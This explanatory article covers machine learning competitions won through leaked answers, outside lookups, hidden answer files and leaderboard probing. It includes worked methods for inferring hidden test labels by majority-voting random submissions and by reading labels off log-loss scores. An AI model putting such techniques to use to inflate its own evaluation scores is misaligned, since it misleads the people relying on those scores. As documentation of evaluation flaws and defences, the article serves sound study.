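# Machine learning competitions won without the technique they were meant to test

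## What a competition result is taken to show

In a machine learning competition, independent teams build systems for the same task over a fixed period, and the organisers rank the systems by score. A machine learning system acquires its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Companies, universities and research groups often run these competitions to advance a particular technique, yet many of them let entrants use any method. The prize can then go to a team that found the answers in the data files, wrote a program by hand, or exploited a quirk of the score. Drawing conclusions about the technique from such a result takes some care.

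### The parts of a contest

The competition format goes back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, had to judge whether the artificial intelligence projects it funded were making progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the agency set a concrete task, published the data for building systems, and measured every system on data its builders had not seen. Contests still work this way. Entrants build their systems from the training data, and the organisers score those systems against test answers that entrants cannot see.

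Entrants want to know how they are doing during the contest, but each test score they see reveals a little about the test answers. Organisers therefore usually split the test data. They use one part for the public leaderboard, which is visible during the contest, and hold back the rest for the private leaderboard, which gives the final ranking. A team can in principle lead the public leaderboard and come last on the private one, but large gaps are unusual. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, compared the two leaderboards across the contests on Kaggle, a competition platform. Apart from a few outliers, participants' scores differed between the two by an average of about 5–10% of the range of public scores.

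The score should be a single number that everyone knows in advance. In *Challenge design roadmap*, Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) warn organisers against combining several aims in one metric, because the mixture may favour one aim at the expense of the rest. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) gives similar advice and also suggests separate jury prizes for entries of high overall merit that did not get the best score.

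A competition's rules set out, among other things, how often a team may submit and what it must hand in. Some organisers collect only predictions, which don't directly show how a team made them. Others collect the trained system or the code that trains it, which they can run themselves. Prizes range from cash to a slot at a conference. Escalante and colleagues report that money is the strongest draw on Kaggle, and caution that a large cash prize can attract people who exploit loopholes and don't disclose it.

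### Why organisers leave the method open

An open-method competition fixes the task and the score but lets entrants use any method. In a prescribed-method competition, the organisers also restrict how entrants may build their systems. Two sister contests in the video game Minecraft differed in this respect. The organisers of MineRL Diamond limited computing power and practice time and restricted the permitted approaches, so that entrants could not build in their own knowledge of the game. The organisers of BASALT, a contest meant to promote learning from human feedback, placed few restrictions on method. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach "no-holds-barred". Apart from limits on computing and live human help, the main restriction was a ban on extracting extra information from the game's simulator.

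The argument for allowing any method was that the real world does not restrict how people build AI systems, so a contest about real-world problems should not either. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective on the second BASALT contest, gives a more practical reason. Strict rules on method create extra work, since organisers have to check compliance and keep explaining what the rules allow. If organisers only want to know how well anyone can do the task, they have no reason to exclude a method.

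Milani and colleagues say that openness has a drawback. An entrant can usually place high without meaningfully following the organisers' intent, especially in contests on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward) or imitation.

### Learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback means training a system on what people show or tell it instead of on a programmed score. It suits tasks that people can judge but cannot reduce to a formula. Shah and colleagues give the example of summarising an article, where the details a good summary should keep depend on the article. "Feedback" here covers any information about what the designer wants, including information that people supply before the system has done anything.

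A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task. Imitation learning trains a system to copy such recordings. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the system to predict what the person did next from what they saw at a given moment.

Another form is the pairwise choice. A person looks at two attempts and picks the better one, which people can often do even for tasks they could not perform themselves. Choices of this kind do not tell a system how to act, so developers put a reward model in between. A reward model is a model trained on human choices to predict which behaviour people prefer, and its output then serves as a training signal. Suppose the model assigns attempt A the number $R(A)$ and attempt B the number $R(B)$. A standard assumption, which Shah and colleagues also suggest for simulating human judges, is that a person prefers A with probability

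$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(A))}{\exp(\beta R(A)) + \exp(\beta R(B))}$$

where $\beta$ describes how reliably people pick the attempt with the higher number. With $\beta = 1$, equal numbers give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance. Developers adjust the model until its probabilities fit the choices people actually made, and then train the system to produce behaviour with a high $R$.

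People can also score the entries in a contest, as they did in BASALT. An entry may please these judges without having learned anything from people during training.

### From a win to a claim about the technique

Call the method that the organisers say the contest is meant to advance the intended technique. The usual reasoning from a win to a verdict on that technique goes like this:

1. The score tracks the task: a system with a higher score does the task better.
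2. The task needs the technique: nobody will do it well by other means.
3. So the winner shows that the technique works.

People rarely write down the whole argument, but parts of it appear in print. Before the first BASALT contest, Shah and colleagues wrote that they expected good performance to require entrants to use and improve existing techniques for learning from human feedback. This is the second line of the argument, stated as a forecast. Such a forecast is reasonable in a proposal, but someone has to check it once the entries are in.

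The first line often goes unchecked too, at least for benchmarks, which are standing tests that, unlike competitions, have no deadline or prize. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found that only 53.4% came with a justification for treating them as a valid measure of something important. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that scores on benchmarks that shared a format sometimes correlated more strongly with each other than with scores on benchmarks for the same ability. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at the format.

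The conclusion in the third line needs a premise of its own, that the technique accounts for the winner's score. If the score is sound and the task really does require the technique, then every serious entrant used it, and the winner may have come first through better tuning or more computing power. Escalante and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Frank Hutter, who writes that among several skilled teams, the one with the most manpower and engineering drive often wins, and that it is often unclear why one entry does better than another.

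A failure at any one of these points is enough to defeat the argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the image of a bridge, which a single broken span can make useless however solid the others are.

Leakage, in which information about the answers reaches an entrant's model but would not be available in real use, breaks the first premise. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) mention medical data in which the scanner model correlated with how common the disease was. A system could score well by recognising the scanner. Leaderboard probing also breaks this premise, because entrants submit guesses, watch how the public score changes, and infer the hidden answers. A metric gap, which is a way to raise the score without improving what it stands for, breaks the premise too.

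In a scripted, or hard-coded, system, a programmer writes the behaviour as explicit rules. Such a system may do the task very well, in which case its score is accurate, but its success shows that the task does not need the technique the competition was meant to test.

A rule gap exists when a contest's written rules don't forbid a method that defeats its purpose. A gap that lets entrants train on test data undermines the first premise. If the organisers rely on their rules to exclude methods other than the one being tested, a gap that lets such a method through undermines the second.

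### Cheating, other methods and accidents

Discussions of disappointing contests tend to run together three situations that call for different responses.

Cheating means breaking a stated rule, so what counts as cheating depends on what the organisers wrote down. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report on three contests held that year, says that someone labelled the entire public test set of one contest by hand within days of its launch. It advises later organisers to decide beforehand whether entrants may label that data and train on it, and how to enforce the decision. If the rules forbid hand-labelling, it is cheating and the organisers can disqualify the entry, but if the rules don't mention it, it is a rule gap.

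A team that wins an open-method contest with a permitted script is entitled to the prize, but its win does not show that the intended technique works.

A score also sometimes reflects an accident of the test. Bönisch and Losaria describe the M5 contest, in which entrants forecast 28 days of sales at the retailer Walmart. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by around 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores and fitted the usual rise in June. Sales did not rise that way in June 2016, so some teams from the public top hundred fell sharply, while others who had avoided the multipliers climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. Nobody had cheated, and the private leaderboard worked as intended. But it covered only one 28-day period, and if sales had risen as usual, the multipliers would have been mistaken for skill.

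Small test sets can also produce misleading results by chance. A contest on predicting a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans had only about 310 samples, and Bönisch and Losaria found its scores almost indistinguishable from random guessing. For tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, Escalante and colleagues suggest at least $100/E$ test examples, where $E$ is the winner's expected error rate. That means 1,000 examples for an expected error rate of 10% and 10,000 for 1%.

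### Three questions to put to a win

A competition result can be checked by scoring the same systems on new data. The best-known check of this kind concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared their systems for years. Another group built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as it could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept the same ranking, which matters more in a contest than the scores themselves. Organisers can also build the check into a contest by scoring entries on answers that do not exist at the deadline. Sculley and colleagues cite a contest in which 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before any laboratory had determined them. This design makes leaked answers nearly impossible, though it would not remove a metric gap.

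Testing on fresh data of the same kind will not expose a system that fits only the contest's version of the problem, but testing on a changed task can. In the OpenVaccine contest, entrants predicted how fast messenger RNA molecules break down. The hosts later tried the solutions on molecules much longer than any in the contest data, and according to Sculley and colleagues the solutions generalised. A narrow script would probably fail such a test, but so would many learned systems, so a failure does not show which kind of system was tested.

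An ablation removes the intended ingredient to see whether the score falls. It is the only one of the three checks that bears directly on the technique, since a system can pass the other two while the technique contributes nothing. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) complains that researchers too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes a single change produced the whole gain. Winning entries typically combine many changes in this way. For learning from human feedback, a feedback ablation means retraining the same system with the human feedback removed or scrambled. Organisers need to plan for this check in advance, because they have nothing to retrain if they collect only predictions. *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) is largely advice on designing a contest whose results show more than who came first.

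In a hypothetical contest, organisers who want to promote reward models ask for programs that steer a simulated vacuum cleaner in a way that people like. In each of 200 hidden rooms, a judge compares the entry's run with that of a standard program. The score is the share of rooms in which the judge prefers the entry, so 50% means the entry is no better than the standard program. The winner scores 80%. Its builders took a ready-made driving program, tuned it with a reward model trained on 2,000 human choices, and added forty lines of code that make the machine follow the walls.

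The organisers draw 200 new rooms of the same kind, and the winner scores 78%. With 200 rooms, chance alone typically moves a score near 80% by about three points, so this is consistent with the original result. They try L-shaped rooms next, and the score drops to 58%, which shows that some part of the system, learned or hand-written, is tailored to rectangular rooms. Finally, they rebuild the system without the reward model and run it in rectangular rooms again, where it scores 77%.

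The winner cleans rectangular rooms in a way people prefer. But of its 30-point lead over the standard program, 27 points remain when the system is rebuilt without the human choices. The wall-following code is the most likely explanation, though the organisers would have to remove that as well to be sure. They also haven't proved that the human choices were useless, because with so few rooms, the figures are still compatible with a true contribution of ten points. If the rebuilt system had fallen to 50%, they could have credited the human choices with the win, at least in rectangular rooms.

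## Answers left in the data and patterns in the test set

In the vacuum cleaner example, nobody could know beforehand which runs the judges would prefer. But in many real contests, the organisers left the answers, or strong hints of them, in the files they gave entrants.

### What counts as a leak

The standard definition of leakage comes from *Leakage in Data Mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich. Sharma (2026) restates it in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* as the introduction of information about the target that "would not legitimately be available at prediction time". The target is what the model has to predict, and prediction time is when someone using the model in practice would need its answer.

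Rosset and Perlich had already worked out the timing part in an IBM report on two contests that their team won. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) write $x$ for the information a model receives and $y$ for the answer. The model predicts at time $t(x)$, and the answer is settled later, at $t(x)+\Delta t$. Past examples $(x_i, y_i)$ are free of leakage if every value in $x_i$ was on record at $t(x_i)$ and nothing that happened afterwards, including the answer $y_i$, altered it. A model that predicts illness from days off work fails this test. It does well on old records because the illness caused the absences, but it cannot help with someone who has not yet fallen ill.

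This condition is hard to meet when people keep updating the database. The same team tried to predict which companies would buy IBM products, using text from the companies' websites. The team had only the current version of each site, and some sites named the product the company had since bought. The team deleted the obvious product names by hand and accepted that subtler traces might remain.

Whether an input is legitimate depends on what the model is for. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) discusses a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A new patient has no such prescription yet, so the input is a leak. The same prescription record would be a legitimate input for predicting strokes over the following year. *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist for research that uses machine learning, describes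 a similar problem with a commercial tool for predicting sepsis in hospitals. The tool took antibiotics as an input, but doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection.

An input can be legitimate without causing the answer. If Ben lists Anna as a friend on a social network, that is strong evidence that Anna will list Ben. Using this is clever, but it isn't a leak, because a real website would have that information when making the prediction.

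Leakage also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised chance details of its training examples and scores worse on new ones. A leak is usually present in the test data too, so the score stays high there and falls only in real use. Perlich explains this in an interview for Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*. Holding data back is the standard defence against overfitting, but it does not expose a leak when the held-back data have the same flaw, and neither does a private leaderboard based on such data.

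Sharma measured how much various leaks affect a model's score. He trained three kinds of model on eight datasets, each time with and without a leak, for 600 paired comparisons. His main measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Copying a fifth of the test examples into the training data raised AUC by an average of 1.52 points, where a point is 0.01. Using the test answers to help choose the model's inputs added 1.93 points.

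The largest gain, 2.42 points, came from a category that Sharma had filled with random values. He replaced each value with the average answer of the examples that shared it, including test answers, and this alone turned noise into a useful input. Leaks that involved no answers, such as using the test data to decide how to rescale the inputs, made almost no difference. A gain of one or two points is often larger than the margin that decides a contest.

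### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

KDD Cup 2008 was a contest on finding breast cancer in mammograms. Siemens Medical Solutions, the organiser, supplied data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in their images, and entrants had to rank such spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. Each spot came with 117 unexplained measurements and the patient's identification number.

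Those numbers should have been arbitrary. When Rosset and colleagues plotted the data, however, the patients fell into groups with very different rates of cancer:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the test data. The team gave its model the patient's group as an extra input and won with a score of 0.0933, against 0.089 for the runner-up. The highest possible score was 0.1, so the winner caught about 93% of the cancer patients at the permitted rate of false alarms, and the runner-up about 89%. Besides using the patient numbers, the team reordered its predictions to suit the scoring rule. In the interview, Perlich recalls that adding the number improved the model by "easily thirty percent", but does not say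 by what measure.

The team guessed that the groups came from different medical institutions, such as a screening centre and a treatment centre. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to obtain more cancer cases. The team kept its win. Perlich suspects that many rivals thought using the number was cheating. She thinks contestants are entitled to use anything in the contest data, and that nobody would have learned the data were unsound if her team had not tried it.

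Deleting the number might not have solved the problem. Perlich points out that imaging machines differ in their grey levels, so a model can still infer where an image came from. Rosset and colleagues add that the number would not be a leak in every version of the task. If the groups had been regions with different rates of cancer, for example, a model meant for all those regions could legitimately use the region. In this contest, though, a patient's group seems to have depended on whether she had cancer.

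The same team also won that year's INFORMS Data Mining Challenge, in which entrants could exploit a leak without noticing it. Entrants had to identify cases of pneumonia in hospital records, from which the organisers had deleted only the diagnosis codes for pneumonia. Patients treated only for pneumonia were therefore left with records marked as medical but containing no medical condition, and every such record in the test data was a pneumonia case.

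The winning entry had an AUC of 0.88 and the runner-up 0.83. The winning team estimated that a model using only the leak would have scored 0.84, slightly more than the runner-up. The team had written an input to capture the leak, but found that its automatic tool for combining the tables also reached 0.88 without that input. Another team could therefore have won through the leak while believing that its model had learned to recognise pneumonia.

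### Looking up the answers at the source

Entrants can also find answers outside the contest files. Sculley and colleagues report that a few teams in the 2019 LANL Earthquake Prediction contest found and used a research paper that described the test data, with summary statistics and a graph.

The best-documented case of this kind is the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge. The organisers wanted to promote research on link prediction, which means working out who is connected to whom in a network. They released a network of 1,133,547 users and about 7.2 million one-way friendships, with random numbers in place of names. Entrants had to judge which of 8,960 further friendships were real, and half were invented. During the contest, forum users learned that the data came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site.

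Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) describe what they did with this information in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*. They downloaded the friendship lists of about two million Flickr users and set out to match the contest's random numbers to real accounts. They began with the most popular users, who were nearly the same people in both copies of the network. For each pair of popular users, with sets of followers $X$ and $Y$, they calculated the overlap

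$$\frac{|X \cap Y|}{\sqrt{|X|\,|Y|}}$$

which is 0 when the two share no followers and 1 when they have exactly the same ones. Two users whose followers overlap heavily in one copy should overlap heavily in the other. By comparing the two tables of overlaps by eye, the team identified ten users.

A program then extended the matches outwards. If an unidentified user's known neighbours were also neighbours of a certain Flickr account, the two were probably the same person. At first the program accepted a match only if the two shared at least four neighbours and the account fit clearly better than the next candidate. The ten matches grew to about 120,000, and 99.3% of those the team could later check were correct.

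In the final entry, the team looked up 57.0% of the test friendships directly. For another 18.7%, it had several candidate accounts that all led to the same answer. It predicted the remaining 24.3% with an ordinary link prediction model, trained on test friendships whose answers it had already looked up. The entry beat 118 other teams with an AUC of 0.981. Cukierski, Hamner and Yang came second with 0.969, using the intended technique. *Graph-based Features for Supervised Link Prediction* explains how they trained a standard model on 94 features of the network.

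The lead of only 1.2 points came from the lookup. Narayanan and colleagues' link prediction model scored 0.953 on the full test set, even though it had trained on part of that set. Without the lookup, the model would have lost to the runner-up.

The team told the organisers about its method once it had a clear lead, and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the entry and remarked on its novelty. Narayanan and colleagues say they entered mainly to draw attention to the risk. Perlich places their method closer to cheating than to the leaks she studies, since the team knew what it was doing. But the definition of a leak depends on the information used, whatever the entrant intended. The Flickr data were a leak because a website that wants to suggest new friends cannot consult a later copy of its own network.

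### Boats, timestamps and duplicates

Test examples can also reveal answers by resembling each other or the training data. In 2016 and 2017, the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, ran a Kaggle contest to identify fish in pictures from cameras on fishing boats. A boat tends to catch the same few species, and a fixed camera always shows the same deck, so a model could do well by recognising the boat instead of the fish. In the final stage, the organisers tested entries on pictures from other boats, where this no longer worked.

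Because the camera sees the deck at prediction time, the deck isn't quite a leak under the definition. It is a reasonable clue on the boats in the training data and becomes misleading only when someone uses the model on a new boat, which is what the charity needed to do. So a contest can pass the timing test and still have a test set too similar to the training data to show whether a model can do the job.

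Other patterns have nothing to do with the task. Sculley and colleagues describe two from a 2021 Kaggle contest on finding artificial signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their answers without resetting the timestamps, so entrants could work out the answers from the timestamps. They had also added the artificial signals with a program that stored numbers less precisely than the telescope did. They carefully matched the averages, but the rounding left a tiny difference that was enough to separate files with artificial signals from those without.

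The order of the examples can be just as informative. In a 2018 contest on detecting advertising fraud, the organisers' sorting put positive events last among those with the same timestamp. In a 2023 contest on predicting how fast AI programs run, the organisers shuffled two groups of test data with the same random seed, the starting value that determines the shuffle. This put both groups in the same order, and teams improved their scores by applying the order of one group to the other.

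If an example is duplicated across the training and test data, a model can memorise its answer. In forecasting contests, the duplicate may be a stretch of a time series. *tsdataleaks* (2024), which introduces software for finding such leaks, describes how they can arise when organisers build new series by joining randomly chosen blocks of old ones. The values that entrants must forecast in one series may then appear in the published history of another.

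### Answers hidden inside a winning entry

In all these cases the organisers had made a mistake or overlooked a public source, but the PetFinder contest of 2019 involved deliberate fraud. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, asked entrants on Kaggle to predict how quickly each pet would find a home. Entrants submitted code and could attach outside data to it. Kaggle then ran the code on test data that entrants could not see.

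The winning team had collected the outcomes for the test pets from the website and disguised them in one of its attached files. Its code looked up the true answer for roughly one pet in ten and used an ordinary model for the rest. That was enough to win without a suspiciously perfect score. Benjamin Minixhofer, another entrant, found the hidden answers while helping the site put the winning entries to use. In January 2020, Kaggle disqualified the team, which had won $10,000.

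Like Narayanan and colleagues, the PetFinder team took answers from a public website, but unlike them, it hid what it had done. PetFinder.my could easily have ended up using a worse model than those of lower-ranked honest teams.

### Contests on predicting human preferences

Some recent contests are directly relevant to learning from human feedback because they ask entrants to build something very close to a reward model. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and pick the better one. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran it, released over 55,000 of these conversations with the users' choices and offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting the choices in a hidden test set. WSDM, an academic conference, held a multilingual version that ended in February 2025.

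An entrant could gain an illegitimate advantage in such a contest by finding the test conversations, with their votes, in another public collection. Golubev's account of the 2024 contest, *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, reports no leak. He says the winner trained very large language models on the choices and then trained a smaller model to reproduce their predictions. He also says the final ranking changed considerably, with his own team dropping to 33rd. Such changes don't by themselves indicate a leak, since teams also change places when they have tuned their entries too closely to the public leaderboard.

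In a separate dispute over the Arena's own chatbot ranking, critics complained that some AI companies had access to far more Arena data than others, and argued that training on it could improve results by 112%. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this figure came from a different test, a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model instead of human voters.

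*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* distinguishes training on the test set from training on the test task. A company that trains on old votes to learn what people like is training on the task. Those votes exist before anyone asks the next question, so they are legitimate under the definition. They would become a leak if the same questions came back in the test, because the model could repeat answers that people had already approved. Unequal access to the votes is unfair even without a leak.

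An entrant who uses a language model may also benefit from leaked data without knowing it. Developers train these models on text from the internet, which can include the test data of past contests. Sculley and colleagues wrote in 2025 that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about standard Kaggle test sets. A team that builds its entry on such a model may be submitting answers from its training data. The group therefore recommends treating a test as leaked once anyone shares its data online or sends them to a model over the internet.

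### When everyone may use the leak

If all the entrants know about a leak and the organisers allow them to use it, nobody is cheating or has an unfair advantage. The leak can then seem like part of the task.

In the INFORMS contest of 2010, entrants had to predict whether a share price would rise or fall over the next hour. The data contained prices at five-minute intervals. In a table like this, the price an hour later, which a real trader would not know yet, is twelve rows further down. According to IEOR Tools' *INFORMS Data Mining Competition leaders used Open Source software* (2010), written by one of the entrants, most of the leading teams used future information. Perlich says of a stock market contest that an AUC above 0.55 means something has gone wrong.

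KDnuggets' *Predicting stock price movements (over 60 minutes)* (2010) shows that the organisers kept these entries in the overall ranking and published a second ranking of entries that had not used future information. No team was in the top three of both. The organisers invited the overall winners to present their methods, but only the second ranking bears on whether the methods could forecast prices.

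The future prices were a leak whatever the rules allowed and however many teams used them, because a trader cannot see the next hour's price when making the prediction. The rules determine only whether an entrant who used those prices cheated.

A leak shared by all the teams can raise every score without changing the overall ranking. Suppose a leak reveals 600 of 1,000 answers to everybody, and on the rest team A is right 80% of the time and team B 75%. Their scores are then 92% and 90%. Team A still wins, but its lead has shrunk from five points to two, and only 400 examples now distinguish the teams.

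A leak that is open to everyone can still determine which technique appears to be best, because some methods benefit from it more than others. In Sharma's experiments, duplicated test examples raised the AUC of random forests, which combine many decision trees, by 2.55 points, but raised that of logistic regression, a simpler method, by only 0.65. When the test answers were used to help choose the inputs, logistic regression gained about 2.5 points and random forests only 0.74.

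### What the remedies miss

The most obvious remedy, removing the revealing information before releasing the data, does not always work. The organisers of the 2008 pneumonia contest did this, but the gaps they left gave information about the answers. Removing names did not protect the Flickr network either. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that anyone can release a useful social network that resists this kind of matching. Differential privacy, which adds noise to released summaries, could hide individual users, but it would limit the kinds of model entrants could build.

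If the task is to predict the future, organisers can cut the data off at prediction time. Rosset and colleagues say this guarantees there is no leak if organisers do it properly, which requires a reliable date for every entry in the database. The hospital records in the pneumonia contest had no reliable dates. Many tasks also have no natural before and after. In the radio telescope contest, entrants had to determine whether a recording contained a signal, and a cut-off date would not have removed the difference in rounding.

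Organisers can also split the data by group, so that no boat or patient appears in both the training and the test data. In the fisheries contest, this would have exposed much earlier the models that recognised boats. It does not help with clues that all the groups share, such as files saved in order of their answers.

Checking the data before release catches some leaks. Software such as *tsdataleaks* can look for a known pattern. Rosset and colleagues recommend plotting the data without any particular expectation, which is how they noticed the patient numbers. They also recommend being suspicious of results that seem too good. In the pneumonia contest, the AUC of one of their models rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when they treated the number of diagnoses as a set of categories instead of a quantity. A jump of that size from such a minor change suggested a leak. But this check requires some idea of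 what a reasonable score would be, and a leak that added only one point would probably go unnoticed. Even after winning both contests, the team was not certain that it had found all the leaks.

A ban on outside data would have ruled out the Flickr lookup, but only for entrants who obeyed it. Narayanan and colleagues considered enforcing such a ban with a rule from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, that required winners to hand over their code and a description of their method. Inspectors would spot an entry made up only of looked-up answers, but they would have much more trouble detecting a team that trained a large model on those answers to gain the last point or two it needed. Separate rankings have a similar weakness, because the organisers must know who used the leak, and the pneumonia contest showed that entrants themselves may not know whether they did.

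The most thorough protection is to withhold the test data from entrants and run their code for them. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) recommends this over the common Kaggle practice of releasing the test data without the answers, after finding that entrants in two contests often used the released data to prepare their inputs. Sharma's results suggest that this habit matters little when it only affects rescaling or filling in missing values. Withholding the data also stops entrants from studying them for patterns or labelling them by hand.

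Running entrants' code on hidden test data could not stop the PetFinder team, which had submitted the answers along with its code. It also does not help when the training data contain the same false clue as the test data, because the model learns to use the clue before the organisers run the code. And if the organisers report scores during the contest, entrants can use them to infer some of the hidden answers.

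## Learning the test labels from the leaderboard

The simplest way to infer hidden answers from a leaderboard is to change one answer at a time and watch the score. Suppose a contest asks for yes-or-no answers, and the public score is the share that match the labels (the correct answers) for 4,000 of the test examples. An entrant submits a file, changes one answer and submits it again. If the score rises by 1/4,000, or 0.00025, the new answer is right. If it falls by that much, the old answer was right. If it doesn't change, the example is not among the 4,000.

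This is slow, because Kaggle usually mixes the public and private test examples without marking which are which. If the 4,000 public examples are scattered among 12,000, two in three changes fall on private examples and don't affect the public score. An entrant with 700 submissions would learn about 233 labels and, by guessing the rest, score about 53%.

### A majority vote of random guesses

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt described a method that gets much more out of the same 700 submissions, and Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed it formally. It has three steps:

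1. Submit many files of random answers, with one coin flip per example.
2. Keep the files that score above 50% and discard the rest.
3. For each example, take the answer that most of the kept files give, and submit the result.

The entrant never has to look at the data. To see why the score rises anyway, let $n$ be the number of public labels and $k$ the number of random files. A random file gets half the labels right on average, and its score has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.0079 for 4,000 labels. The files that land above half do so by about 0.8 standard deviations on average (exactly, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$). A kept file is therefore right about any given public label with probability

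$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}} \approx 0.5063$$

That is a tiny advantage, but about 350 of the 700 files have it. On a typical label the right answer gets 177.2 of the 350 votes, which is 2.2 more than half. Chance moves the count by about 9.4 votes, so the right answer is ahead by 0.236 standard deviations. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below $z$ standard deviations above its mean, the majority is right with probability

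$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right) = \Phi(0.236) \approx 0.593$$

So the vote scores about 59% on the leaderboard, while the luckiest single file out of 700 would score about 52.5%. The vote's lead over 50% grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, so four times as many submissions double it. An entrant who also reversed every answer in the discarded files would have 700 files that score slightly above 50% instead of 350, and the vote would reach about 63%.

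The vote is right half the time on any other labels, because the entrant chose the files without information about those labels. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The vote's public score moved well away from 50%, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

A score of 59% is too low to win most contests, but the entrant can use the same trick with two good models instead of coin flips. Each random file takes some answers from one model and the rest from the other, and the vote gradually gets better at picking the right model for each example.

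### Reading labels off the log loss

Some scores reveal far more about the test labels than the share of correct answers does. In many contests, entrants submit a probability for each possible answer, and the organisers score these by log loss. The loss on one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the entrant gave to the correct answer. The score is the average loss over all examples, so a perfect entry scores zero.

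Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, showed how to work backwards from this average to the labels. Take a test set of 512 images in three categories. For 511 of them, the entrant gives each category a probability of one third, so each contributes $\ln 3$, or 1.0986, whatever its label. For the remaining image, the entrant submits 0.90 for category A, 0.09 for B and 0.01 for C. The reported score then has only three possible values:

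| True category | Loss on that image | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.105 | 1.09667 |
| B | 2.408 | 1.10117 |
| C | 4.605 | 1.10546 |

A single submission settles the label with certainty.

The batch version infers the labels of several images at once. In Whitehill's small example, the entrant picks the probabilities so that the first image adds 2 to the total loss if it belongs to category A and 1 if it belongs to B, while the second adds 8 for A and 4 for B. Category C adds less than 1 for either image. If the average loss over the two images is 3, the total is 6, which is only possible if the first image belongs to A and the second to B.

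With six images there are $3^6 = 729$ possible combinations, and the entrant needs probabilities that give each a recognisably different total. Whitehill found a suitable set by random search but could not find one for seven images. Contest sites usually limit how close to zero a probability may be, which caps the loss on each image, and every extra image triples the number of combinations that must fit into the same range.

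Whitehill tried the attack on a 2017 Kaggle contest, run with Intel and MobileODT, that asked entrants to sort cervical scans by the treatment most likely to work. In the first stage, Kaggle reported the log loss on all 512 test images and allowed five submissions a day. Whitehill tested his code on single labels, then moved on to batches of four and later six. Without training a classifier or downloading the images, he recovered all 512 labels in fewer than 100 submissions and reached a loss of 0.00000. He tied with several others and ranked fourth of 848.

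In the second stage, the organisers enlarged the test set but kept computing the leaderboard from the same 512 images, so Whitehill's perfect score stood for about two more weeks. The final ranking, which decided a prize of $100,000, used the whole enlarged set. He had answered "one third each" for all the new images, and he dropped to 225th. Even that rank was inflated, because the 512 images he had already solved made up a quarter of the final test.

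### How organisers defend the labels

The main defence is the private leaderboard. If nobody receives a score on the private labels before the deadline, neither attack can reveal those labels. Whitehill's final rank shows that the private test should contain no example already used in a public score.

Contests also have to hide the private scores from entrants, who could otherwise use the majority vote to fit the labels that decide the prize. According to Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API*, Kaggle's web interface was sending entrants their own private scores and ranks while contests were still running. Entrants could read them with the browser's developer tools. Kaggle said the fault might have existed since 18 November 2019, and users reported it in December 2020. The company identified one person who it believed had gained an advantage,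 and expected most results to stand.

A private test set gradually becomes less useful if organisers keep reporting scores on it from one contest to the next. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

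Organisers still have reason to protect the public leaderboard, since entrants use it to decide what to try next and an unreliable one, like BASALT's, can mislead them. Kaggle limits the number of submissions, but organisers must cut submissions to a quarter to halve the lead gained by the majority vote. A limit of five a day did not hinder the log-loss attack. Entrants can also get around a limit by opening several accounts, although contest rules normally forbid this.

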